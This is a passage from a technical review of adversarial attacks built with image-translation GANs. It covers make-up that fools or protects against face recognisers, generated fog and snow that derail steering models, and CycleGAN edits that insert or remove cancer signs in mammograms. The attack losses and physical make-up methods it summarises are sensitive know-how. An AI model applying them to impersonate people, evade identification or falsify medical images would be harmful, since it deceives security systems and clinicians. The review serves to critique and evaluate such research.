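The control matters more to someone who only wants to go unrecognised, because any wrong answer is enough. A new hair colour or pair of glasses already causes a wrong answer in 7% to 27% of cases.

### Doubtful distances

Kakizaki and Yoshida also wanted to show that their changes are too large for certified defences. They applied randomized smoothing to the ten-person recognisers and found that every certified radius was below 630 in $L_2$ distance, with pixel values from 0 to 255. Much of this limit comes from their settings, because with 1,000 noisy copies of each image, the method cannot certify a radius larger than about 2.46 times the standard deviation of the noise, which is 628 for the stronger noise they used.

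For VGG16, they give the average change as 14,739 for hair colour, 461,290,430 for make-up and 3,589,136 for eyeglasses. The last two are impossible. Each of the 150,528 values in these 224 by 224 colour images can change by at most 255, so the largest possible distance is

$$255\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 98{,}900$$

The reported figures might be squared distances, in which case the actual distances would be about 121 for hair colour, 21,500 for make-up and 1,900 for eyeglasses. The average hair-colour change would then be smaller than the largest radii, so the figures would not support the claim that every altered image lies outside the certified region.

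However, squaring does not explain all the numbers. If 14,739 is a squared distance, the actual distance is about 121, which is equivalent to changing every value by about a third of a brightness level. That could not turn black hair blond. If 14,739 is an ordinary distance, it is equivalent to about 38 levels per value, which is believable. The make-up averages for VGG16 and ResNet-50 also agree to within one part in a million, though they come from different generators. The figures probably contain some other mistake.

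A visible change of hair colour almost certainly exceeds 630. As with the generated digits, the certificate then does not cover the image, but the smoothed recogniser could still identify the person correctly. Kakizaki and Yoshida do not report how often it did.

### Make-up worn in front of a camera

All the attacks described so far edit a picture after the camera has taken it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, call these digital attacks. In physical attacks, the attacker changes their own appearance before the camera takes the picture. An intruder at a door usually has to use a physical attack. Guards may notice the usual props, which are printed glasses, hats and stickers, but make-up is less likely to stand out because many people wear it.

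Lin, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Real-World Adversarial Examples Involving Makeup Application*, tried this with CycleGAN. The source domain was 2,286 photographs of eight laboratory colleagues without make-up, and the target domain was 361 photographs of other people wearing it. The attacked model was a VGG16 classifier that identified the eight colleagues. Nobody can paint a design onto a face with pixel accuracy, so Lin and colleagues blurred each generated face before showing it to the classifier in training. With $\Phi$ as the blur and $y$ as the correct person, the attack loss is

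$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \max\Big(Z_y(\Phi(G(x))) - \max_{i \neq y} Z_i(\Phi(G(x))),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

Setting $\kappa$ to 5 pushed the generator to fool the face recognition model by a much larger margin than in the StarGAN attack. The total loss added the term containing $\kappa$ to CycleGAN's loss, with weights of 100 on the cycle loss (ten times the original) and 50 on the identity loss.

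After training, Lin and colleagues chose the most natural-looking designs, and one colleague wore them as real make-up in front of a phone camera. In the untargeted attack, the classifier recognised the wearer in 0% of video frames and mistook them for one particular colleague in 34%. The painted design visibly differed from the digital one, so the attack tolerated some error in applying the make-up. The attack is also unlikely to rely on a hidden signal, because a faint pixel pattern would not survive the blur used in training or being painted on with a brush.

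According to a figure caption in the paper, two versions of the classifier correctly recognised the attacker, apparently without make-up, in 84% and 96% of frames. These figures are therefore the baseline from which recognition fell, although the paper's text presents them as the accuracy of the attack.

The result is weak evidence that make-up can defeat a real system. It comes from a white-box attack by one person on a classifier trained only on bare-faced images of eight people. Any heavy make-up might have caused errors, and Lin and colleagues did not test ordinary make-up. The targeted physical attack failed for some targets. When the target wore glasses, traces of them sometimes appeared in the generated face, so the generator was partly copying the target's appearance. Such attacks can also be laborious. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) describes one that needs photographs of both people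 and a new optimisation for every user.

### Make-up that protects photographs

The same kind of generator can help people who do not want strangers to identify them. Companies and individuals can collect portraits from social media and use a face recogniser to match them to names. A user could run each photograph through an adversarial make-up generator before posting it, so that friends still recognise the person but the software does not. In technical terms, the user is attacking the recogniser to protect their privacy.

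An intruder needs a targeted attack, which face recognition researchers call impersonation, and may need it to work only once. Someone protecting their privacy needs dodging, in which the system fails to match a photograph to the person in it. Dodging has to work on every photograph and against recognisers the user has never seen, including ones built years after the photograph went online.

Most face recognisers compare faces with each other rather than choosing from a fixed list of people. They turn each face into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measure the similarity of two faces by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the system treats the two faces as the same person. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones. Researchers usually choose a threshold that gives a false-accept rate (the share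 of pairs of different people that match by mistake) of 1%.

In *Adv-Makeup*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2021) used this kind of test for a GAN that paints eye shadow. The GAN changes only the area around the eyes, which preserves most of the face without a cycle loss, and extra losses blend the result into the rest of the face. They trained against three recognisers and tested on a fourth, counting an attack as successful if the altered face's similarity to the target exceeded the fourth recogniser's threshold. The thresholds were 0.167 for IR152, 0.241 for IRSE50, 0.302 for MobileFace and 0.409 for FaceNet.

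### A conflict between the attack loss and the cycle loss

A full face of make-up needs a stronger tie to the source. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Protecting Facial Privacy*, developed AMT-GAN, which copies make-up from a reference photograph. Its generator $G(x, y)$ takes a bare face $x$ and a made-up face $y$ of someone else, and should return the first person wearing the second person's make-up. The ordinary cycle loss translates the output back with $x$ as the reference:

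$$\|G(G(x,y),\,x) - x\|_1$$

Hu and colleagues found that the cycle loss conflicts with the attack. The attack loss changes $G(x,y)$ so that face recognisers extract misleading features from it. But $G$ must also extract features from this image to translate it back, and the adversarial changes can distort those features too. The reconstruction then differs from $x$ even if the make-up looks right. To lower the cycle loss, $G$ has to weaken the attack or learn a different translation, and in practice the images get worse. By contrast, the patterns that CycleGAN hides in its images make reconstruction easier, because the two generators learn them jointly.

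Kakizaki and Yoshida combined the same two losses without reporting problems, perhaps because their attack was less demanding. Its loss had a weight of at most 0.5, against 10 for the reconstruction loss, and the attack only had to make the recogniser score the target slightly above the other people in a fixed list. AMT-GAN gives the attack loss a weight of 5, also against 10 for the cycle loss, and has to move a face's embedding towards another person's in several recognisers at once.

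The remedy is a third network, the regularisation module $H$, which removes the adversarial effect from an image and keeps its make-up and content. AMT-GAN applies it after each translation. Let $u = H(G(x,y))$ be the cleaned image after the first one. The new cycle loss translates $u$ back, cleans the result and compares it with the original:

$$\|H(G(u,\,x)) - x\|_1$$

A second term does the same for $y$. $G$ now receives a cleaned image on the way back, so it can make its output adversarial without spoiling the reconstruction. $H$ uses blocks from a network that sharpens low-resolution pictures. The training loss for $H$ falls when recognisers match the cleaned image to the original person, when the discriminators classify the image as real, and when the image's colours still fit the reference make-up.

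Each training round updates the discriminators, then $G$, then $H$, keeping the other networks fixed at each step. The attack loss on $G$ is one minus the cosine similarity between the embeddings of its output and a target face, averaged over three recognisers. Training sometimes resizes the image or adds noise before computing this loss, so that $G$ learns changes that do not depend on exact pixel values. A make-up loss compares the output's colours with the reference's on the lips, around the eyes and over the face. When a face serves as its own reference, a further loss trains $G$ and $H$ to return it unchanged.

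Adding $H$ fixes training but weakens the cycle's guarantee. A small loss now means only that $G$ and $H$ together can recover the original, but the user posts $G(x,y)$ without applying $H$. The reconstruction can therefore be good even if $G$ slightly distorts the face in the posted image, because $H$ can correct the distortion.

$H$ improved image quality modestly. Hu and colleagues report an FID (lower is better) of 37.5 without $H$ and 34.4 with it, compared with 27.7 for the ordinary make-up system on which they built the generator. $H$ thus recovered about a third of the quality lost to the attack. Images made without it also had false shadows, distorted features and misplaced make-up. This comparison covers only image quality, not the attack's success. Hu and colleagues did not ask people whether the faces still showed the same person, and they say common quality measures are unsuitable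 for make-up transfer.

### Match rates before and after make-up

Hu and colleagues trained on 1,115 faces without make-up and 2,719 with it, and tested on 1,000 portraits from CelebA-HQ and 332 from LADN, a make-up dataset. The table shows how often each recogniser matched a photograph to the chosen target. When testing on one recogniser, they used the other three in training. TIP-IM is a 2021 method that adds pixel noise.

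| Recogniser | CelebA-HQ: unaltered | CelebA-HQ: TIP-IM | CelebA-HQ: AMT-GAN | LADN: unaltered | LADN: TIP-IM | LADN: AMT-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRSE50 | 7.3% | 54.4% | 77.0% | 2.7% | 65.9% | 89.6% |
| IR152 | 3.8% | 37.2% | 35.1% | 3.6% | 43.6% | 49.1% |
| FaceNet | 1.1% | 40.7% | 16.6% | 0.6% | 63.5% | 32.1% |
| MobileFace | 12.7% | 48.7% | 50.7% | 5.1% | 46.5% | 72.4% |

The unaltered column also counts matches with the target, so it provides the control that the StarGAN experiment lacked and can be subtracted from the rates for altered images. On CelebA-HQ, AMT-GAN raised the average match rate from 6.2% to 44.9%, a gain of 38.7 percentage points. TIP-IM's average was slightly higher, at 45.3%. AMT-GAN had the higher average on LADN, at 60.8% compared with 54.9%, but against FaceNet it trailed TIP-IM by a wide margin on both datasets.

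Hu and colleagues also sent images to two commercial services and recorded the services' average confidence that the altered face was the target. AMT-GAN scored 64.6 on Face++, compared with 62.0 for the next best method, and 53.5 on Aliyun, compared with 32.4. These are similarity scores, so they do not measure how many photographs would have passed as the target. AMT-GAN also worked better on pictures of women, which they attribute to the imbalance of men and women in the training data.

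At a false-accept rate of 1%, an unaltered face should match a stranger about 1% of the time, but MobileFace matched 12.7% of the CelebA-HQ portraits to the target in the unaltered column. This could be partly due to chance, since there were only four targets, but the threshold may also be too low.

### Reversible make-up and later generators

The owner of a protected photograph may still want some systems to recognise the face in it, for example to authorise a payment. Liu, Ma and colleagues, in *Recoverable Facial Identity Protection via Adaptive Makeup Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (2025), used the cycle loss to make this possible. Their system, RMT-GAN, has almost the same regularised cycle as AMT-GAN, but keeps the cleaning network after training as a recovery module $R$, which an authorised system can use to restore a recognisable face. RMT-GAN's loss includes a term that falls when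 recognisers match the restored face to the original person.

This resembles the recovery network in CycleAdvGAN and may share its weakness. A company that wants to identify people without permission could train a similar network on images from the same generator. If recovery works well for an authorized system, that suggests the protected photograph still contains information that identifies the person.

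RMT-GAN also chooses its target differently from AMT-GAN, which alters every face to match a fixed stranger, even one with a very different face shape. Liu and colleagues compare the positions of 68 facial landmarks and pick at random from the 20% of reference photographs closest to the source, then use the chosen photograph as both the make-up reference and the target. RMT-GAN's average match rate was 66.9% on CelebA-HQ and 88.9% on LADN, compared with 61.6% and 68.2% for CLIP2Protect, a 2023 method that searches a generator's latent codes guided by a text description.

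Part of the improvement comes from easier targets. Even before the make-up is added, a face matches a similar-looking stranger 8.5% of the time on CelebA-HQ and 11.9% on LADN, compared with 6.2% and 3.0% for the fixed targets. After subtracting these rates, RMT-GAN's lead over CLIP2Protect shrinks from 5.3 to 3.0 percentage points on CelebA-HQ but remains large on LADN, at 11.8 points. Published match rates for the same method can also differ widely between papers. Liu and colleagues report 11.5% for TIP-IM against FaceNet on CelebA-HQ portraits, while Hu and colleagues reported 40.7%.

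Recent methods have moved from GANs to diffusion models. *Flux-Guard* (2026) describes one that removes existing make-up and then adds adversarial make-up, using text prompts to relate the two domains, and it still needs no paired photographs. According to *Adv-TGD* (2026), methods that depend on large make-up datasets inherit the demographic bias of those datasets, and a high success rate across different recognisers remains hard to achieve.

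### Protection under realistic conditions

*Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) examines the tests used to measure the success of thirteen face-protection methods from 2021 to 2026. Reported protection exceeds 90% for some methods. The tests often gave the recogniser the wrong pictures and used the wrong thresholds.

A working recognition system finds the face, locates five landmarks, aligns the face by rotating and scaling it to a standard position, and crops it. Most of the thirteen evaluations instead shrank the whole photograph to the network's input size, or at best cropped a box around the face. Among the evaluations Parlayıcı and colleagues could read, only TIP-IM's aligned the face. Nine methods were also evaluated with the four thresholds copied from *Adv-Makeup*. These suit aligned faces fairly well, but recognisers score whole photographs of different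 people as more similar because they share framing and background. On whole images, the copied thresholds give false match rates of 2.3% to 5.4% instead of 1%.

A low match threshold inflates the success rate of impersonation because more pairs of different people count as matches. When Parlayıcı and colleagues ran AMT-GAN themselves, its success rate fell from 30.2% to 14.1% once they set the thresholds for the images in use. Aligning the faces as well lowered it only to 12.8%. For DiffAM, a diffusion-based make-up method from 2024, the rate fell from 31.6% to 14.7%. The DiffAM paper reports 75.8%, and Parlayıcı and colleagues could not explain most of the gap. Changing only the reference make-up moved DiffAM's success rate on one recogniser from 49% to 81%.

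The make-up attacks did hold up when Parlayıcı and colleagues shifted the grid on which the software samples each photograph by half an output pixel. AMT-GAN lost 2.0 percentage points and DiffAM lost 1.2. MI-FGSM, a standard attack that adds pixel noise, lost up to 55.5 points in a similar test of dodging. The make-up attacks therefore seem to rely on broad changes to the face rather than on a fine pattern that resizing would destroy.

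Impersonation is in any case the wrong measure for privacy. Parlayıcı and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a photograph can match a stranger and still match its owner. They tested dodging with MI-FGSM and with their own earlier attack, which concentrates its changes on the face. For each, they also made a version that takes account of alignment, by passing the image through the alignment step during optimisation. *LowKey*, a protection method from 2021, had already done this, but later methods dropped it. The table shows how often 99 protected photographs escaped a match with the owner's unprotected picture, in two laboratory tests and on the commercial service Face++:

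| Protection | Whole image | Aligned face | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 72.0% | 13.0% | 13.1% |
| MI-FGSM, optimised through alignment | 76.0% | 65.0% | 56.6% |
| Face-focused attack | 100.0% | 72.0% | 61.6% |
| Face-focused attack, optimised through alignment | 99.0% | 99.0% | 88.9% |

The aligned test predicted the commercial result much better than the whole-image test. On Amazon's Rekognition, at Amazon's documented match threshold, the two aligned versions protected 54% and 74% of the photographs, up from 8% and 18%. None of these four attacks uses make-up, and Parlayıcı and colleagues did not test the make-up methods for dodging. Even the best result leaves about one photograph in nine recognisable to Face++ and one in four to Rekognition, and a tracker may need only one match to identify someone.

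## Generated weather that misleads driving models

Snow or fog can change nearly every pixel of a road scene without moving the road. The correct steering should stay about the same, so a tester can change the weather in a camera image and check whether a driving model's output changes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) did this with generated snow and rain in *DeepRoad*. They trained the generator on unpaired pictures without an attack loss, so the tests find only errors that ordinary bad weather happens to cause.

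### Testing without a correct answer

Software testers normally compare a program's output with the correct answer, but for many inputs nobody knows the correct answer. Metamorphic testing instead checks a relation between two outputs. For example, a program that computes sines must satisfy $\sin(-x) = -\sin(x)$. If it returns 0.64 for 0.7 and −0.61 for −0.7, the tester can tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing the sine of 0.7.

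For a steering model, the output $C(x)$ is an angle instead of a class. Zhang and colleagues require the angle for the translated picture $G(x)$ to stay within a bound $b$ of the angle for the original:

$$|C(G(x)) - C(x)| \le b$$

They count each frame that breaks this rule as an inconsistency, and try bounds from 10° to 40°.

The rule can't detect an error that the model makes in both kinds of weather. A model that always steers straight ahead would pass every test. The rule also counts a frame as a failure when the model is wrong in sunshine but right in snow. Testers therefore need to measure accuracy on ordinary pictures as well.

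An earlier system, DeepTest, drew rain as lines across the picture and made fog by dimming the picture and mixing in a smoky pattern. Zhang and colleagues judged these images so unrealistic that a driving model's error might reflect a flaw in the test rather than in the model. They instead used UNIT, one of the translation systems in which Bashkirova and colleagues later found hidden information. For each domain, UNIT has an encoder that compresses a picture into a code and a generator that turns a code into a picture. A sunny and a snowy view of the same street should have the same code, so encoding a sunny frame and passing the code to the snow generator should add snow. Training combines GAN losses, a cycle-consistency loss and a loss for reconstructing each picture within its own domain.

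The sunny pictures were 20,826 frames of driving video from Udacity, an online education company. For snow and rain, Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 frames each from a single YouTube video and removed the rain frames that showed moving wipers. They tested three public steering models:

| Model | Snow: off by more than 10° | Snow: off by more than 40° | Rain: off by more than 10° | Rain: off by more than 40° |
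|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 11,635 | 10,239 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | 4,839 | 653 | 710 | 71 |
| Rwightman | 334 | 14 | 656 | 0 |

Rwightman was the steadiest of the three, although the other two ranked above it in Udacity's steering competition. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn did badly because it keeps no memory of earlier frames, whereas Chauffeur uses the previous 100.

The translation could also be responsible. Autumn begins by computing optical flow, the apparent motion between successive frames, but UNIT translates each frame separately. If the snow texture changes at random from frame to frame, the optical flow will include motion that never happened. In the rain test, every frame that changed Autumn's prediction by more than 10° changed it by more than 40°. This looks more like a general breakdown than a response to how hard it was raining.

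A simple control could have helped to separate the effects of bad weather from those of the translator's flaws. UNIT can encode a sunny frame and decode it as sunny again, which adds some of the flaws but no bad weather. Zhang and colleagues did not report steering errors on such frames, and they judged the realism of the translations from examples. UNIT does not always preserve content well, and most of its label maps in Bashkirova and colleagues' tests were wrong.

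The steering rule may fail in snow. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) left snow and rain out of its tests because a slippery road may require a different steering angle. However, its list of conditions that keep the correct angle includes "winter".

### Fog trained to change the steering angle

Machiraju and Balasubramanian (2020), in *A Little Fog for a Large Turn*, turned this kind of test into an attack by adding an attack loss to CycleGAN. A steering model is a regression model, meaning that it outputs a number, so its answers are not simply right or wrong. A change of a tenth of a degree is harmless. Machiraju and Balasubramanian therefore wanted the foggy picture to move the model's answer by at least a minimum deviation $\theta$, which they set to 0.5 radians, or about 29°. Their total loss is

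$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CycleGAN}} + \alpha\,\big(\theta - |C(G(x)) - C(x)|\big)$$

with $\alpha = 0.2$. The second term falls as the steering angle moves further from the model's own answer on the clear picture. The absolute value makes the attack untargeted, since a swerve to the left counts as much as one to the right.

The clear pictures came from a driving dataset published by Sully Chen. Machiraju and Balasubramanian used every twelfth frame, about 3,700 in total, to avoid near-duplicates. A similar number of foggy pictures came from Foggy Zurich, a dataset of photographs taken in and around the city. Unlike the clear pictures, these showed a dashboard and a wiper, so the researchers cropped the bottom of each. Other differences between the two collections probably remained, and CycleGAN's discriminators reward the generator for copying those along with the fog.

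The attacked models were AutoPilot, a variant of a steering network from NVIDIA, and a model from the company Comma AI. On ordinary test pictures, their root-mean-square errors were about 12° and 13°. Machiraju and Balasubramanian also repeated the attack with another translation system, DistanceGAN, which adds a loss for keeping the distances between pairs of images. The table shows how far the attack loss moved the steering angle, in radians, with standard deviations:

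| Translation system | AutoPilot | Comma AI |
|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 1.09 ± 0.9 | 0.76 ± 0.7 |
| DistanceGAN | 1.31 ± 0.5 | 0.58 ± 0.54 |

These figures compare steering in fog made with and without the attack loss. They show that the loss has a large effect, on average about 62° for AutoPilot with CycleGAN, but not how far the attack moved the model from its steering angle on the clear road. For example, if the model steers at 0 radians on the clear picture, 1.09 in ordinary generated fog and 0 in adversarial fog, the measured deviation is 1.09, even though the adversarial fog did not change the steering from the clear picture.

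In a later test in the paper, the two models had deviations of 1.81 and 1.88 radians on adversarial fog. If Machiraju and Balasubramanian measured these relative to the clear pictures, the attack worked, moving the steering by more than 100° on average. They do not report the share of pictures that reached the minimum of 0.5 radians, which would have been the natural success rate.

### A minimum deviation that does nothing

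Training changes the generator's weights $w$ according to the gradient of the loss. Since $\theta$ is a constant, its gradient is zero:

$$\nabla_w\big(\theta - |C(G(x)) - C(x)|\big) = -\nabla_w\,|C(G(x)) - C(x)|$$

The generator therefore receives the same training signal whether $\theta$ is 0, 0.5 or 1. The attack loss also keeps rewarding larger deviations after a picture has passed the minimum, so only CycleGAN's own losses limit the attack. The balance between these losses and the attack loss depends on $\alpha$ alone.

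The average also hides failures. If one picture moves the steering by 1 radian and another doesn't move it at all, their average attack loss is $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$. Two pictures that each move it by 0.5 radians have the same average, but only the second pair meets the stated goal on every picture.

A hinge would make the minimum matter:

$$\max\big(\theta - |C(G(x)) - C(x)|,\; 0\big)$$

This loss has the same gradient as before while the deviation is below $\theta$, and zero gradient above it. The first pair of pictures now has an average loss of 0.25 and the second pair a loss of zero, so training focuses on the pictures that do not yet fool the model. Once a picture's deviation passes $\theta$, training can focus on making it realistic. The StarGAN attack on face recognition used its margin $\kappa$ in the same way.

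Machiraju and Balasubramanian nevertheless report that $\theta$ made a difference. With $\theta = 0$, the attack loss soon became strongly negative and the pictures got much worse. With $\theta = 1$, training took longer but the pictures were about as good as with $\theta = 0.5$. A hinge in their code would not explain this, because with $\theta = 0$ it would always be zero, which would have switched the attack off. The differences may come from chance variation between training runs, or the researchers may have stopped training when the loss reached a certain value, since $\theta$ does affect the value of the loss.

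Raising the weight $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 0.5 ruined the images, and at 0.8 the losses kept oscillating.

### Can a driver still see the road?

Machiraju and Balasubramanian hold their attack to a sensible standard, which they call task-perceptual similarity. The altered picture may look different, but people must still give the same answer for the task, in this case the steering angle. They did not test this. Instead, they asked ten people, who had not seen the clear versions, whether the fog looked real compared with photographs from Foggy Zurich. Fog can look entirely real and still fail the standard if it hides the road. On average, about 48% found the CycleGAN fog real enough, and 44% the DistanceGAN fog. When the participants compared the quality of fog made with and without the attack loss, 43% preferred the CycleGAN fog made with it. With only ten participants, these percentages are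 very rough.

Thin fog probably leaves the correct steering angle unchanged. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) simulates fog for a laser scanner by keeping each measured point at distance $d$ with probability $e^{-kd}$, where $k$ sets the density of the fog. Contrast in a camera image fades in roughly the same way. With $k = 0.06$ per metre, about 55% of the contrast remains at 10 metres but only 5% at 50 metres. In such fog, a driver could follow the road just ahead but might not see the next bend, and should slow down. The steering angle recorded at normal speed in clear weather is then no longer a fair standard.

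Machiraju and Balasubramanian recognise that a blank picture could also produce the desired deviation, and they rely on the cycle-consistency loss to prevent this. But the generator could hide the road in fog and still keep this loss low by leaving a faint pattern from which $F$ can redraw the road. Chu and colleagues found such patterns in generated street maps.

The same problem affects their defence. They retrained both steering models on foggy versions of the training pictures, and the deviation on foggy test pictures fell from 1.81 to 0.17 radians for AutoPilot and from 1.88 to 0.20 for Comma AI. The test fog came from the same method as the training fog, so the retrained models may just have learned features specific to this generator's images, perhaps including a hidden pattern that reveals the road. Stronger tests would use real fog, or a new generator trained against the retrained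 model.

### Attacks on street-scene segmentation

A driving system may also contain a segmentation model, which turns the camera picture into a label map. According to *AdvSPADE* (2019), norm-bounded attacks have only a limited effect on such models. Two unrestricted attacks use different methods to keep the labels correct.

AdvSPADE trains a generator with an attack loss to turn a label map into a matching street scene. The map is both the input and the correct answer, so the attack needs no cycle-consistency loss. However, someone has to draw the map, and training requires photographs paired with their maps. A tester who evaluates a segmentation model usually has such pairs already. The attack lowered a model's class overlap from 0.62 to 0.01. This drop reflects real errors by the segmentation model only if the generated scenes match their maps. If the generator paints a hedge where the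 map has a car, "vegetation" is the correct label but is scored as an error.

Shen's *Unrestricted Controllable Attacks for Segmentation Neural Networks* develops AdvDRIT, which adds an attack loss to a disentangled translation system. That system, from *Diverse Image-to-Image Translation via Disentangled Representations* (2018), learns from unpaired pictures. It represents each picture by two codes, one for content that both domains share and one for attributes specific to a domain, such as lighting. Changing only the attribute code should give the same scene in a different style.

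The system separates the codes by training its encoders to keep information about a picture's domain out of the content code. This can go wrong when the domains differ in content, as the collections of cats and dogs did. If pedestrians appear more often in the clear pictures than in the foggy ones, their presence helps identify the domain, so the training pushes the encoders to leave them out of the content code. The separation therefore does not guarantee that the labels stay correct.

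Shen reports that AdvDRIT had a much better FID than pix2pix on Cityscapes and ADE20K, and improved the attack success rate by 38% over other methods, including PGD. The comparison with PGD favours AdvDRIT because PGD has to limit how much it changes the pixels.

### Strong weather or reliable labels

In newer generators, changing the weather still conflicts with preserving the scene. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoAWG*, write that existing methods have trouble combining good image quality with usable labels. Their system gives extra protection to the objects that matter most for safety. *RealWeather* (2026) translates the weather in driving videos and reports that some competing systems preserve the scene better because they make more cautious edits. Scene preservation alone is therefore not enough to judge a generator, since an unchanged video would keep its labels accurate but would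 not test a driving model in different weather.

Some objects are also harder to preserve than others. *DILLEMA* (2025) combines a language model with a diffusion model to make new versions of test pictures. People agreed that the new versions preserved the road in 98.9% of the driving pictures and the vehicles in all of them, but the pedestrians in only 84.6%. The pedestrian figure is uncertain because it is based on 13 pictures, two of which did not preserve the pedestrians. Even so, a picture can be a valid test for a steering model but not for a pedestrian detector.

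Baresi and colleagues automatically checked whether each edit preserved the road. A segmentation network finds the road in the original and edited pictures, and a filter discards the edit if the two shapes differ too much. The researchers then showed people pairs of pictures and asked whether the road had the same shape and direction. People agreed with each other on 87 pairs. The filter had accepted 51 of these, but people judged that 3 of the 51 (about 6%) showed a different road. The filter also rejected 16 edits that people considered valid.

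### Tests in which the model steers

DeepRoad and the fog attack test the model on recorded pictures, so a wrong prediction does not affect the next picture. On the road, a small error moves the car and changes the camera's next picture, and the car may then recover or drift further. Baresi and colleagues therefore placed their edited pictures inside a driving simulator, where the model's predictions controlled the car.

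They compared three ways of editing with diffusion models. Instruction editing alters the whole picture according to a written command. Inpainting leaves the road's pixels alone and repaints the surroundings, while a third version adds a light revision of the whole picture to make it more coherent. Adding up their results for four driving models, in nine conditions such as autumn, desert and dust storm, gives the following totals:

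| Editing method | Edits that the filter rejected | Collisions and departures from the road |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction editing | about 48% | 411 |
| Inpainting | less than 1% | 97 |
| Inpainting with revision | 12% | 92 |

The total of 600 failures was about 20 times what Baresi and colleagues found with the simulator's own weather and times of day. But more than two thirds came from instruction editing, which people rated the least realistic of the three methods and which changed the road most often. Baresi and colleagues accept that unrealistic pictures may have misled the driving models. The 97 failures with inpainting are better evidence because that method preserves the road by design.

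The diffusion models took between 0.9 and 2.2 seconds per picture, far too slow for a simulator that produces several frames a second. Baresi and colleagues therefore trained CycleGANs to imitate them, which cut the time to 12 milliseconds and made successive frames more consistent. In this case, matched pairs were available because the target pictures were edits of simulator frames.

They also retrained the driving models on the edited pictures and tested them in the simulator's own conditions. Failures fell by 35% on average, and by up to 82% in fog. This result is more convincing than the one for the fog attack because the test fog came from a different source than the training pictures.

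### A real car in rain and glare

Lambertenghi and colleagues altered the live camera images of a Volkswagen while a steering network drove it at 20 km/h on a public street. They applied simple filters such as blur, raindrops and colour shifts, at five strengths, after first measuring how much each one changed the steering angle on recorded pictures.

Steering error in the recorded test correlated only moderately (0.56) with the car's failure rate on the road, and none of the five combinations of filter and strength that looked worst on recordings was among the five that failed most often on the road. A raindrop filter caused a fairly large steering error on recordings, yet the car completed the route with that filter at full strength. A filter that imitates frosted glass caused less than a third of that error but made the car oversteer at the filter's three highest strengths. A large deviation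 on single pictures, as in DeepRoad or the fog attack, therefore justifies further investigation but does not measure danger on the road.

Their fog filter was never used on the road because it took 288 milliseconds per frame, and the limit was 33. A trained generator might be fast enough, since Baresi and colleagues' CycleGAN took 12 milliseconds, though with smaller images and different hardware.

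Lambertenghi and colleagues then retrained the steering network on filtered images and drove it on a wet road, with mud on the windscreen, in low sun and with real raindrops. It completed all 12 runs, while the original network completed only one of 12. The training and test runs used the same street, which may have made the task easier. The filtered images did not look much like real weather, so retraining can help without a realistic generator or an attack loss.

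The robotaxi company Waymo also uses generated weather in testing. Waymo (2026) describes a model that generates matching camera and laser-scanner data for scenes such as light snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, a flooded street and a tornado. Waymo's *Creating an all weather driver* (2025) explains that the company also drives in snowy cities and on closed test tracks, where its cars can lose traction on real ice.

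## Mammograms with signs of cancer added or removed

A generator can change the evidence for a diagnosis, for example by adding a tumour to a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), whereas adding snow to a road scene should not change the correct steering angle. In *Injecting and removing malignant features in mammography with CycleGAN* (2018), Becker, Jendele and colleagues tried to add and remove signs of cancer without radiologists noticing.

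Nobody can make paired data for this task, because a breast cannot both have and not have a cancer at once. The closest substitute would be two mammograms of the same woman, taken before and after she developed cancer. Lee and Nishikawa (2024) write in *Improving lesion detection in mammograms by leveraging a Cycle-GAN-based lesion remover* that such patients are extremely difficult to find. The breast may also change in other ways between the two mammograms.

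### A CycleGAN between healthy and cancer images

Becker and colleagues used 680 mammograms of 334 patients from two public collections, BCDR and INbreast. They put 362 images in the healthy domain and 318 in the cancer domain. The cancer domain included every INbreast image with a score of 3 or more on the BI-RADS scale, which radiologists use to report how suspicious a finding is. A score of 3 means "probably benign", so some of the cancer images may have shown harmless lumps.

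The attack was aimed at people, so the system had no target model and no attack loss. CycleGAN's ordinary losses were enough. As with the mismatched collections of cats and dogs, the GAN loss rewarded a change of content. Becker and colleagues made the mismatch as large as possible. No image in one domain contained a tumour, while in principle every image in the other did, so the generator could match the cancer collection only by adding signs of cancer.

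The model learned to make these changes in stages. At first it adjusted brightness and contrast, then it added or removed glandular tissue. Later it thickened the skin, which can be a sign of cancer, and finally added or removed distinct masses. It tended to place new masses on top of existing structures, such as islands of breast tissue or harmless calcium deposits.

Adding masses generally produced more realistic images than removing them. This may be partly due to the cycle-consistency loss. After $F$ removes a tumour, $G$ has to put the same tumour back in the same place, so the "healthy" image must still contain information about it. $F$ can leave visible traces of the tumour or encode the information in a faint pattern, as CycleGAN did in the street maps it generated.

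### What three radiologists saw

Becker and colleagues ran the experiment at 256 by 256 pixels and again at 512 by 408. Three radiologists rated each image from 1 to 5 for the likelihood of cancer and judged whether someone had altered it. The first test used 60 images and the second 72, half of them altered.

The results are areas under the curve (AUC). For the cancer ratings, the AUC is the probability that a random cancer image gets a higher rating than a random healthy one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Becker and colleagues scored altered images against their original class, so a successful attack lowers the AUC. The journal version, *Injecting and removing suspicious features in breast imaging with CycleGAN* (2019), gives these averages:

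| Image size | Cancer ratings, original images | Cancer ratings, altered images | Telling altered images from originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 × 256 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 512 × 408 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.94 |

At the smaller size, the radiologists could not reliably spot the altered images, but their cancer ratings hardly changed. They may have missed the alterations because these were slight. One radiologist's AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.63, though this could be chance (p = 0.06), and the other two rated altered images as accurately as originals. The preprint's conclusion that a "substantial proportion" of small images would be misdiagnosed is therefore too strong.

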